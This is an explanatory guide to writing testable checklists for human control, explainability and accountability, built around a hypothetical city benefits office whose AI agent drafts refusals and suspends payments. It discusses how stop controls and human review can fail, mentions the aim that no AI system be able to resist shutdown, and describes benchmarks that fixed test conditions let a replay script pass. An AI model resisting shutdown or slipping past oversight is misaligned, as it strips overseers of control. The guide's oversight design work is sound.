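# Design checklists for human control, explainability and accountability in AI systems

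## What human sovereignty, explainability and accountability ask of an AI system

Organisations that build, buy or regulate artificial intelligence tend to make the same three promises: people will stay in charge (in political terms, human sovereignty), someone will be able to give the reasons for what the system produces (explainability), and somebody will answer for the results (accountability). A design checklist turns such promises into requirements that a development team can check a particular system against.

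A hypothetical city benefits office runs an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through software tools, often many in a row, without asking before each one. The agent reads each application for financial support, along with the attached payslips and tenancy agreements, and drafts a decision for a caseworker to sign. It can also send letters and suspend payments without a signature.

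An AI agent drafts a letter refusing a woman's application for help with her rent, a caseworker signs it, and the office sends it. If this is the first of several hundred bad refusals, who can stop the agent? Who can tell the woman why the office refused her? If the refusal was wrong, who has to answer for it and pay her what she was owed?

The caseworker here is the reviewer, the person who checks the system's outputs or actions and may reject them. The woman is an affected person because the system helps decide her case, although she never uses it and may not know it exists.

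### Telling the principles apart

Human sovereignty is the principle that people keep final authority over which decisions AI systems make and can take those decisions back. The phrase is political, and engineers cannot test a system for it directly. The part they can test is human control, meaning whether people can limit, override, stop and undo what the system does. In the benefits office, for example, they can test whether a supervisor can withdraw the agent's permission to suspend payments, and how long it takes to restore a payment suspended by mistake.

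Explainability means that a given person can learn why the system produced an output, in enough detail for what that person must do. One explanation will rarely serve everyone, because people have different tasks. The applicant has to decide whether to send in a missing payslip or to appeal. The caseworker has to know which document to open before she signs. An engineer looking for a fault probably needs a record of what the agent read and in what order.

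Accountability means that identified people or organisations must answer for what the system does and correct its mistakes. If the system wrongly suspends a payment, for example, the responsible office must restore the payment as well as apologise.

A system can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an office supervisor can halt an AI agent within a minute and has practised doing so. A woman asks why the office turned her down, but staff can find only a draft marked "not eligible". The office can control the agent but cannot explain the decision, and halting the agent would not tell her what to correct.

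Now suppose the explanation is excellent, and everyone who looks at the file agrees that the agent counted the applicant's March payslip twice, which pushed her income over the limit. The software vendor points out that the office wrote the income rules. The office replies that the vendor's product misread the payslip, and the caseworker says that she signed what was in front of her. No one takes responsibility for the error, and the refusal is not reversed.

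In a third version, the office's policy document names the head of benefits as the person accountable for the agent. But the agent runs on the vendor's account, only the vendor's engineers can withdraw its permissions, and they answer support requests only on working days. If the agent starts wrongly suspending payments on a Friday evening, the head of benefits will have to answer on Monday for a weekend of suspensions she could not stop.

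### Where the phrase "human sovereignty" comes from

In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, an opinion essay that TIME published on 1 December 2026, Marshall (2026) warned that the world is approaching a point where key decision-making across global society could pass from humans to machines. The Institute for Sustainable Development's policy paper *Human Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) also uses the term "human sovereignty", by which it means human authority over consequential decisions.

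The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is the nearest thing to an agreed text, although it does not use the words "human sovereignty". A coalition of faith groups, labour unions, conservative media figures, progressive campaigners and AI researchers wrote it in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, announced it on 4 March 2026. The first of its 33 principles is that "Humanity must remain in control" and that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. The next is that humans should have both the authority and the capacity to understand, guide, forbid and override these systems.

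These principles are popular. Hardin (2026) reported in the launch press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, that 83% of Americans polled agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, more than agreed with any other principle. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. The individuals include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice.

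That breadth makes it harder to build a system to the text. In the version from the New Orleans meeting, the signatories agree with "the spirit" of the principles. A sentence that Bannon and Rice can both sign is bound to leave open who counts as "humanity" in a given office at a given time. Some of the principles also combine several requirements. Under "Failure Transparency", people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm and who is responsible. The double-counted payslip meets the first requirement but not the second, so a checklist would need a separate item for each.

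### Whose authority an item protects

The principles in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* give authority to different groups of people. The off-switch belongs to "human operators". Under the principle on enfeeblement, AI systems should empower their users. People have the right to see, correct and delete personal data about themselves. Decisions about AI's role in transforming work and civic life require democratic support rather than "unilateral corporate or government decree". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation, added its own statement asking that workers help shape when and how employers deploy AI.

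Other writers place sovereignty with the individual. *Sovereignty and AI* (Kallevik, 2026) defines it as a person's practical ability to steer their own digital fate, which has nothing to do with flags or borders. This includes knowing where their data are and how others make decisions about them. On that reading, sovereignty in the benefits office belongs to the applicant, and the caseworker's override button matters only if the applicant can get someone to press it.

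The same ambiguity appeared in European advice in November 2026, when two advisory groups to the European Commission, one of scientists and one of ethicists, jointly called for the protection of human agency. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary on that call, begins with the question of whose agency the advisers meant. It describes a hypothetical housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. Each morning she sees a list with a one-line reason beside each name, and she may move anyone up or down. She has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. She has some formal authority but very little in practice, and the applicants cannot reach her at all.

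These claims to authority can also conflict. When the benefits supervisor stops the agent, wrongful suspensions cease, but so does the drafting of decisions, and people who were about to receive money wait longer for it. The stop control protects the office's authority over its system, but using it may disadvantage applicants for a day or two. Similarly, a caseworker may override a refusal because she knows the family. If she can do this freely, the next family, with the same income and a different caseworker, may get a different answer, so the office might insist on a second signature. And if the elected city council has voted to use the agent, a team of caseworkers who decline to work with it are asserting their own authority against that of the voters.

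Authority for humanity as a whole affects the benefits office in one way. The drafters want no AI system to be able to resist shutdown. For the office, the question is whether the agent it has bought stops when someone tells it to in the middle of a task.

These points don't establish who should hold authority, but they do mean that "a human can override the system" is too vague for a checklist. "The caseworker who signs can change any draft decision" protects the system's user, while "An applicant can have her case decided again by someone with the power to change the result" protects the affected person. The benefits office could easily pass the first and fail the second, and readers of the checklist should be able to see which it has passed.

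### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Designers have a standard vocabulary for people's role in an automated system. European documents often start from the definitions in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a self-assessment questionnaire that the High-Level Expert Group on AI, independent advisers to the European Commission, published in July 2020.

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person has the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
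- **Human-on-the-loop** means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed, and monitors it once it is running.
- **Human-in-command** means that a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. That includes deciding not to use it in a given situation, setting how much discretion staff keep, and making sure that someone can override its decisions.

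The experts invite organisations to tick as many of these as apply, and all of them might apply in the benefits office. The caseworkers who sign decisions are in the loop. Letters and suspensions go out without a signature, so at most a supervisor is on the loop, watching a screen that shows what the agent has done. The director who decides that the agent will never handle disability claims is in command. An office that describes its agent as having "a human in the loop" would be right about refusals but misleading about suspensions, which can leave a tenant short of rent within days. The label has to be attached to a particular action, because a reader learns very little from a label for the whole system.

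Another gap in the definition of human-in-the-loop is that it refers to a capability to intervene, which a caseworker who signs two hundred drafts without opening any of them still has. Crick (2026) reports in *Human rights in the loop* that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered this problem in September 2026. The committee concluded that a human's mere presence in the loop is not meaningful involvement, and that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a chief scientific adviser in the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds from engineering that the reviewer must also have real permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He proposes controllability, authority and contestability as joint tests of whether human involvement has any substance.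 If one of them is missing, the person in the loop can hide that the organisation has in effect handed the decision to the machine.

A limit of twelve seconds per name would alone make review by the housing clerk, or by a benefits caseworker, inadequate. A diagram of either system would not reveal this, because it would still show a box marked "human review".

### What a checklist can do, and what counts as evidence

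People use checklists either to remind a competent team of steps it already knows but might skip under pressure, as pilots and surgical teams do, or to make a team discuss risks that nobody has yet worked out. The High-Level Expert Group on AI mainly had the second use in mind and wrote that its questions aim at "encouraging thoughtful reflection to provoke appropriate action", but its list contains both kinds. The question of whether the team has provided a stop button, or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, is a reminder, because the team can know the right answer in advance. The question of whether the system could lead its users to rely on it too much requires thought, and a bare yes or no is almost useless.

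A tick beside a reminder should mean that the thing is there and works, while a tick beside a discussion question can only mean that the team discussed it. The useful product of that discussion is whatever the team wrote down or changed afterwards. Suppose the benefits team asks what would happen to applicants if the agent were off for a whole day, and somebody realises that no caseworker has drafted a decision by hand for a year. The team now knows it needs a manual procedure that staff have rehearsed, and it can add that to the list as a reminder.

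Both sorts of question can be answered with a mere declaration that the system meets a requirement, without the test result, log or document that would be evidence of it. The Institute for Sustainable Development draws the same distinction for the whole industry, saying that institutions have to make trust verifiable because corporate commitments only assert it. The European experts also attached a disclaimer to their list, declining to guarantee that a system assessed with it complies with the requirements it covers.

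In the benefits office, the gap can matter even when it is quite small. The supervisor has seen the stop button, so when asked whether staff can stop the agent, she says yes and believes it. When the team runs a drill, she presses the button at ten o'clock. The agent stops drafting, but the log shows that eleven letters it had already placed in the mail queue went out over the next few minutes.

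## Choosing published checklists and legal requirements to start from

The benefits office can start its checklist from lists of questions that public bodies and companies have published and anyone may copy. It can also draw on a European Union law with requirements for systems like the office's agent. The lists are voluntary, and most of the legal requirements do not apply yet, so a team has to decide how much weight to give each.

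### ALTAI and its questions

In Europe, the obvious first candidate is ALTAI, a self-assessment questionnaire from July 2020. The High-Level Expert Group on AI developed it over two years and piloted an earlier version with organisations in the second half of 2019. The pilot included fifty in-depth interviews with selected companies and two public questionnaires, one for technical and one for non-technical people. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's official web page for the list, *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020).

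The questions fall under seven requirements. Human control belongs mainly under human agency and oversight, explainability belongs under transparency, and accountability is a requirement of its own. The other four cover robustness and safety, privacy and data handling, fair treatment of different groups, and effects on society and the environment. On agency, the experts ask whether people could be confused about whether a decision came from an algorithm, and whether the team has procedures to stop users relying on the system too much. On oversight, they ask whether the people overseeing the system have been specifically trained to do so, and whether the team can detect and respond to harmful effects. On accountability, they ask whether independent third parties can audit the system, and whether people it harms have a way to seek redress.

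The explainability part has only two questions, on whether the team explained the system's decisions to the users and whether it keeps surveying users to see if they understand them. In the benefits office, the user is the caseworker. The woman whose application for rent support the office refused is not a user, so the office could answer yes to both questions without telling her anything. Yet the experts' introduction to these questions calls for explanations to everyone affected, as far as possible, so that people can contest decisions. A separate group of questions on traceability is more useful to an engineer because it covers whether the team can find out which data and which model or rules led to a particular decision.

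Organisations can answer almost every question in ALTAI with just "yes". A manager who has shown caseworkers one slide about over-reliance could truthfully report that she has a procedure against it, without having to check whether it worked. The experts' disclaimer that they do not guarantee an assessed system's compliance is therefore justified. They intended organisations to adapt the list by picking the elements that fit their system and adding their own, and they recommend a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, procurement officers and the front-line staff who will use the system.

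ALTAI's glossary states that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. This principle is more useful to the benefits office than many of ALTAI's questions. The agent's refusals go to a caseworker but its suspensions don't, so the suspensions should get more testing.

### Lists that follow the work

ALTAI has no timetable, so a team could open it a week before launch and only then discover that the system keeps no record of which documents it read. Adding one that late may be expensive. *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) attaches tasks to stages of development to prevent this. The European Commission requested the guidance for research projects that seek EU funding, but it is neither mandatory nor official EU guidance.

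They divide development into six phases: setting objectives, specifying requirements, high-level design, collecting and preparing data, detailed design and development, and testing. During high-level design, for example, the team has to include a way for the system to record its decisions so that people can review them. During testing, the team should treat a departure from the ethical requirements as seriously as a software bug. They consider a system unfinished if it does its job but fails those requirements. They also ask teams to test whether affected people understand the system's purpose and limits, which goes further than ALTAI's survey of users.

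The guidance ends with a checklist of statements to mark "Yes" or "No". Only a "No" requires a written explanation of how the project will reduce the risk, so "Yes" takes less work. A project manager who is tired by the end of a long form will probably be tempted to tick "Yes".

The AI Risk Management Framework, first released by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in January 2023, is broader. It is voluntary, is meant for whole organisations, and groups desired outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. One outcome is that the organisation has defined, assessed and documented its processes for human oversight. The "measure" function comes closer to requiring evidence than anything in ALTAI, since it covers choosing metrics and recording test results. In July 2025 the White House told NIST, in its AI Action Plan, to revise the framework, so a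 team that borrows from it should note which version it used.

Company lists tend to be shorter and more focused on the user interface. SAP, the German business software company, has an *AI Design Quality Checklist* for the designers of its products. The first question is whether AI is necessary to solve the problem, which ALTAI does not ask so directly. Later questions cover whether users and administrators can review, apply and decline the AI's automations, and whether the design shows why the AI recommends something before the user commits to it. Some items are weakly worded. Designers must say whether they have "thought about" letting someone overrule the system or turn its AI features off, so a designer who considered this and decided against it has met the item. SAP has firmer requirements outside the checklist. Every AI use case must go through an impact assessment, and a steering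 committee has to approve the high-risk ones.

| List | Order | Intended readers | Answers | Fit for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI, by the High-Level Expert Group on AI | By principle | Mixed teams that develop, buy or use AI | Mostly yes or no, without evidence | One question on oversight of self-learning or autonomous systems |
| Ethics by Design, by Dainow and Brey | By stage, with a final checklist by principle | EU-funded research projects | Tasks to complete, then yes or no; a "no" needs a mitigation | Covers decisions a system makes alone, but not its separate tools |
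| NIST's framework | By function | Organisations of any size or sector | Documented outcomes, including measurements | General enough to apply, with little detail on agents' permissions |
| SAP's checklist | By design topic | SAP's own designers | Yes or no, often about whether designers considered something | Covers declining automations and switching the AI off |

All four fit AI agents poorly because they were written mostly for systems that produce a recommendation, which a person then acts on or ignores.

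### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, explains that these include certain systems that give people access to essential public services. Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses, covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce or revoke them, as the benefits office does. The Act exempts some preparatory tools, so the vendor might argue that its agent only prepares decisions for caseworkers, but that is hard to sustain if the agent can suspend payments on its own.

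The Act gives different duties to the organisation that develops a system or puts it on the market (the provider) and the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Here the vendor is the provider and the office is the deployer.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but less than a month before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Lawmakers delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

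A public body may have even longer. If a high-risk system is already in use before the rules start to apply, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So the benefits office could in principle run an unchanged agent for more than three years from now without meeting the high-risk requirements. Planning on that would be unwise, because vendors of AI agents often replace the underlying model, and any replacement that counts as a significant design change would end the exemption.

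The table below shows which articles relate to each principle. The subjects of Articles 9, 12, 13 and 14 follow Smith's list in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary on the draft standards. The dates are for an Annex III system that is new in December 2027.

| Article | Subject | Principle it serves | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Staff's understanding of AI | Human control | Provider and deployer | February 2025 |
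| 9 | Risk management | All three | Provider | December 2027 |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Accountability | Provider | December 2027 |
| 12 | Logging | Accountability, explainability | Provider | December 2027 |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Explainability, human control | Provider | December 2027 |
| 14 | Human oversight | Human control | Provider | December 2027 |
| 25 | Agreements with suppliers | Accountability | Provider and its suppliers | December 2027 |
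| 26 | Duties when using the system | Human control, accountability | Deployer | December 2027 |
| 27 | Assessing the impact on fundamental rights | Accountability | Deployer | December 2027 |
| 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Explainability | Provider and deployer | August 2026 |
| 86 | Explaining an individual decision | Explainability | Deployer | August 2026, with a complication |

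The postponement of parts of the Act doesn't cover Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. But the article concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Lawyers could argue about what an applicant may demand in the meantime, but the office can avoid that dispute by giving her the explanation.

Article 4 also applies already, but the European Union's amendment weakened it. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A training video would arguably be enough, so an office that wants to know whether its caseworkers can spot a wrong draft will have to check this itself.

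The amended Act mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, under a heading for emerging technologies not covered by other codes. Assessment bodies can use the entry to state their competence, but it adds no requirement for developers.

### The unfinished European standards

The Act's articles are general, and engineers need more specific requirements to test against. Harmonised standards are meant to provide them. These are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, and the Commission has asked for them in ten areas, including logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which in practice means that an authority that doubts the system has to show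 that it breaks the law.

None of the standards most relevant here had reached that point by mid-2026. The logging standard is Part 1 of the *AI trustworthiness framework* from CEN, a European standards body. It went out to public enquiry, when national members and others comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026. The catalogue gives its publication date as 30 May 2027, which leaves the Commission about six months to review the text before the high-risk rules start. The draft also builds on three documents that were unfinished when it appeared, covering risk management, quality management and logging at international level. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), entered enquiry in the same month. The international logging standard had reached its final draft by June (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026).

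The human oversight part is further behind. In March 2026 the Serbian standards institute approved a project to adopt it, which ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists under the title "Transparency and human oversight". The German institute had begun its own project by the end of May. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists the part as "Human oversight" and gives September 2026 as the date of the draft. A developer who expected one document to cover both subjects should check where the transparency requirements are now.

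The drafts may deserve more attention than drafts usually do. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies can now skip the final vote on AI standards if the enquiry goes well, and they will save the comments for the next edition. A standard published this way could closely resemble the enquiry draft, including any faults that commenters found in it.

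For now, a developer can rely on the wording of the Act and take ideas from the drafts without claiming compliance with them. The logging draft, for example, usefully treats an expected change that fails to happen as an event, so the log might need to show that the agent did not restore a payment when it should have. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is less help than a vendor may suggest. The European Commission says the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard.

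### The starting set for the benefits office

The office bases its checklist on the articles in the table and follows them now, because its agent can already suspend someone's rent support and the harm to a tenant would be the same in 2027 as in 2030. For Article 27, it can start with the data protection impact assessment that EU privacy law requires for high-risk uses of personal data, because the amended Act lets deployers reuse the relevant parts.

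It takes the questions on oversight, traceability, explainability and accountability from ALTAI, plus one from the robustness section about tested fallback plans. It rewrites the two explainability questions to cover the applicant as well as the caseworker. It passes the privacy and fairness questions to the colleagues who already run those reviews, since each item on a longer list is likely to get less attention.

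The order of work follows Dainow and Brey. Their advice on acquisition matters most here because the office is buying its agent. They say the buyer should ask the vendor, before signing a contract, to explain its oversight mechanisms and show samples of its documentation. They also hold an organisation responsible for the ethical state of any AI system it uses, even one built by someone else. If the office accepts this responsibility before signing, it will find it harder to blame the vendor later for a misread payslip.

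One statement in their final checklist is that the system does not make decisions by itself about vital issues or in ways that significantly affect people. The office's agent suspends payments without a signature, so the office has to answer "No" and then either describe how it will reduce the risk or take that power away from the agent.

The office borrows only two questions from SAP: is AI necessary for the task, and can staff easily search a history of what the AI did? It uses NIST's framework only if the vendor already keeps records in that form. Those records may then serve as evidence for the office's own checklist items.

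Most of the borrowed questions call for a single answer about the whole agent, but the office needs separate answers for drafting a refusal, sending a letter and suspending a payment. It will still have to write its own questions for each of these actions.

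## Turning a principle into a checklist item that a system can fail

Each item on the benefits office's checklist states one requirement, along with its owner, the stage of work it applies to, a test, a pass mark and the consequence if the system fails.

Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, describe eleven training sessions with ethics reviewers, engineers, students and policymakers. Participants readily raised concerns but struggled to turn them into practical measures. The trainers therefore made them first say which requirement each concern fell under, but didn't measure whether this improved learning.

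*REBAR* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous systems, works downwards from a principle to testable criteria, then to behaviours such as detecting objects that matter for the task, and finally to something a tester can record, such as whether the system detected a particular vehicle. The benefits office may find it easier to start from a person who could get hurt, because nobody can tell from the words "human oversight" what would count as a failure of it. The steps are then:

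1. Name the person the item protects. "Users" is the wrong answer if the system can harm someone who never uses it.
2. Describe the feared failure as an event that could happen on a particular day. "Loss of control" is too vague.
3. State the property that would have prevented the event.
4. Choose a test with a result that an outsider could observe, and specify the conditions.
5. Set the pass mark before anyone runs the test, since a team that has already seen its score will be tempted to call it good enough.
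6. Name one owner who has the power to delay a launch, and the stage at which that person needs the result.
7. Fix what happens on failure. If the launch goes ahead either way, a busy team will skip the test.

### The stop button, rewritten

In ALTAI, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the team ensured a "'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation when needed". Almost any team can say yes, because even having the vendor's telephone number could count as a procedure. The question doesn't specify who decides that a stop is needed, how long it may take, or whether "an operation" means the letter the agent is writing or the forty letters queued behind it. The benefits office could have answered yes both before and after the drill in which eleven queued letters went out.

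Here is the same question after the seven steps:

| Part of the item | Stop item for the benefits agent |
|---|---|
| Person protected | Someone about to receive a wrong letter or lose a payment |
| Failure feared | A supervisor stops the agent on a Friday evening, but letters and suspensions already in the queue still go out |
| Property | After a stop, nothing the agent has started reaches an applicant or changes a payment |
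| Test | On a copy of the live system, with at least 20 letters and 5 suspensions waiting, a script triggers the stop at a random moment in 280 trials, and a duty supervisor does so from her own desk in another 20. A tester checks the logs of the mail and payment systems |
| Pass mark | In all 300 trials, no letter leaves and no suspension takes effect more than 60 seconds after the stop |
| Owner and stage | The head of benefits, before the agent first gets permission to send or suspend, and again after any change to its model, tools or queues |
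| If it fails | The agent may only draft until it passes a complete new set of trials |

The office based the sixty-second limit on the harm the agent could do in that time, not on what the software can manage. At busy times the agent sends about four letters a minute, and a caseworker can phone four people the same day to tell them to ignore a letter. Whether four wrong letters are tolerable is a value judgement. *A Practical SAFE-AI Framework for Small and Medium-Sized Enterprises* (2025), which concerns medical AI, makes the same point about acceptance criteria in general and recommends writing them with patients, clinicians and other users. The office might consult a tenants' group on the limit before taking it to the vendor.

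The tester checks the mail system's log because the agent's own screen would have shown "stopped" throughout the drill. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that, when agents operate software through its screen, testers verify success against the application's internal records as far as possible.

The last row turns the item into a release gate, a point in development that a system may not pass until it meets named items. The penalty is deliberately limited to withholding two permissions, because a head of benefits who would hesitate to cancel the whole project would probably be willing to do that.

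### How many trials are enough

Suppose the stop works in all 300 trials. The office still can't claim that it always works, only that failures are rare. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials this gives 0.99%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 3/n is a good approximation unless n is small. The office can therefore say that the stop's failure rate is "below about 1%". A stop with a higher failure rate would get through 300 trials without a failure less than one time in twenty.

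Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this bound for early medical trials, where a few patients without side effects can make a treatment look harmless. They also use it to work out how many patients a trial needs. Up to 31% of patients on initial doses of the cancer drug cisplatin may lose some hearing permanently. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with that treatment is below 31%.

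The formula works only when there are no failures. One failed stop in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, so the item requires a complete new set of trials after a repair. Rerunning just the failed trial would hide the failure. A trial still fails if a second press works, because the letters have gone by then. D'Oro and colleagues similarly criticise a common measure of AI agents because it counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, even though each attempt changes the state of the application.

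Caseworkers will miss some wrong drafts, so a pass mark of zero failures makes no sense for them. To estimate how many they miss, the office can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes that testers put into a reviewer's queue. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers detect and correct. If caseworkers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, the observed catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 90%. Catching 240 of 300 gives the same observed rate but narrows the range to about 75% to 84%.

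These ranges are 95% Wilson intervals. For an observed share p in n trials, with z = 1.96, the two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval contains every candidate for the true catch rate that would make the observed result unsurprising, meaning that the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of the candidate rate. The standard error is calculated from the candidate rate. The simpler textbook interval calculates the standard error from the observed share, and is badly wrong when that share is near 0% or 100%. If caseworkers caught 30 out of 30, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, although thirty cases cannot prove that they catch everything. The Wilson interval would run from about 89% to 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because many of the rates it reports are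 close to zero.

Small samples can also make confidence intervals unreliable when scores are not extreme. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small tests of language models with known true scores. Even with 100 questions per test, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, or a Bayesian alternative, for simple pass-or-fail results.

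The office should apply its pass mark to the lower end of the interval. If the lower end must be at least 75%, catching 240 of 300 seeded errors just passes, but catching 24 of 30 fails. Caseworkers would have to catch 28 of the 30 to pass.

### When the formulas mislead

Both calculations depend on independent trials under conditions that resemble real use. If a script presses stop 300 times in one night, always with the same letters in the same queue, the results may count as only one trial.

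D'Oro and colleagues showed how misleading fixed test conditions can be. They recorded the clicks and keystrokes a leading AI model had used to complete tasks, then replayed them with a small script that took no input from the screen. On OSWorld, a test in which every task starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On the team's own test, which varied the data, the appearance and the starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%. The benefits office can likewise vary the length of the queue, the time of day and the task the agent is doing.

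Seeded errors have a similar problem. If ten caseworkers each check thirty of them, the 300 results are not independent, because careful caseworkers catch far more errors than hurried ones. In the extreme case, where each caseworker catches either everything or nothing, the office has only ten observations, and the interval of 75% to 84% is far too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for this clustering gives unreliable intervals when the sample is small. The office should at least report each caseworker's results alongside the total.

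The stop item also mixes two kinds of trial. All 300 trials test the software, but only 20 also test whether a supervisor can find the button and press it. Twenty trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 14% for the supervisor's part, so the office shouldn't quote the 1% figure for it.

### Scaling an item to the stakes

A 1% failure rate is easier to judge as a yearly risk. If the office stops its agent ten times a year, the chance that at least one stop will fail is roughly one in ten. That risk may be acceptable if the agent handles letters but too high if it handles rent.

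| Action to halt | Harm if the stop fails | Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a refusal | Little, since a caseworker still has to sign | 5% | 59 |
| Sending a letter | Distress, which a phone call can limit | 1% | 299 |
| Suspending a payment | A tenant may miss the rent | 0.1% | 2,995 |

At two minutes each, 2,995 trials would take a test system about four days, and the office would have to repeat them whenever the vendor changed the model. Reducing the harm from a late stop may take less work. If every suspension waits until the next working day to take effect, a stop that works ten minutes late hurts nobody, provided that it also cancels pending suspensions. The office chooses to delay suspensions and keeps the 300 trials.

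*The Social Responsibility Stack* (Basir, 2025) requires designers to match severe risks with controls that prevent, detect and limit the harm. The office could add an alert for when the agent suspends more people's payments than usual, and a time limit for restoring a payment. The European experts tie the need for explanation to how badly a wrong output could hurt someone, so a letter confirming receipt of a payslip probably needs no explanation test.

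The number of items also needs a limit, because an office that lets forty items block a launch will soon be granting exceptions. Prégent and Grinbaum's trainees often wanted to adopt dozens of measures, so the trainers allowed them eight and made them defend their choices.

### Recording trade-offs between items

Checklist items can conflict. Prégent and Grinbaum give the example of audit logs, which strengthen accountability but create privacy risks. They advise looking first for a different measure that meets both requirements, then explaining which requirement takes priority if none exists. The European experts similarly want organisations to acknowledge each trade-off openly, weigh its risks to safety and people's rights, and document the reasons for the decision.

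The sample sizes above create a trade-off of their own. If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check a draft, 300 seeded errors take up fifty hours of work, during which real applicants wait. Thirty would take five hours but leave the office unable to distinguish good reviewing from mediocre. The entry in its records could read:

> The catch-rate item conflicts with the item on waiting times. We will use 300 seeded errors over three months, which will take about fifty hours and make applicants wait slightly longer. We considered using 30 errors, but the result would be too imprecise. The head of benefits made this decision and will reconsider it if the average wait grows by more than a day.

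Someone who disagrees can see from this entry who pays for the decision and what would change it.

### The dispute over turning values into metrics

The stop item was fairly easy to write because people broadly agree on what a stopped agent is. They agree much less on what counts as "a fair decision" or "meaningful review", and critics doubt that a threshold can capture either.

When a checklist item sets a number to reach, teams may pursue the number instead of the value it is meant to measure. Social scientists call this Goodhart's law or Campbell's law, which *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) explains as the tendency of an indicator to become less reliable the more people use it as a target. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) heard the same worry from the 48 technology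 workers who helped them develop a fairness checklist. One said that an item with a number to reach "becomes easy to game, without making things more fair". The finished checklist has no thresholds, and teams that use it must define their own fairness criteria.

A badly chosen metric can also hurt the people it should protect. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, discuss a bank that uses AI to decide on loans. In simulations, a system that used equal approval rates across groups as its measure of fairness gave disadvantaged groups many loans they couldn't repay, and the defaults could leave those groups worse off overall. Aiming instead for equal rates of loans that borrowers can't repay avoided that disparity. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp conclude that a team should first decide which understanding of fairness suits the situation and then use it to justify the metric,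 and that a single metric will seldom be enough.

Basir argues that organisations rarely attach metrics, thresholds and enforcement to their principles, so these often remain aspirational and hard to audit. He wants designers to get approval only if every principle has at least one metric, one threshold and one enforcement mechanism. His examples, which include a system that decides who is eligible for public benefits, are only illustrations, and he leaves trials in real organisations to future work.

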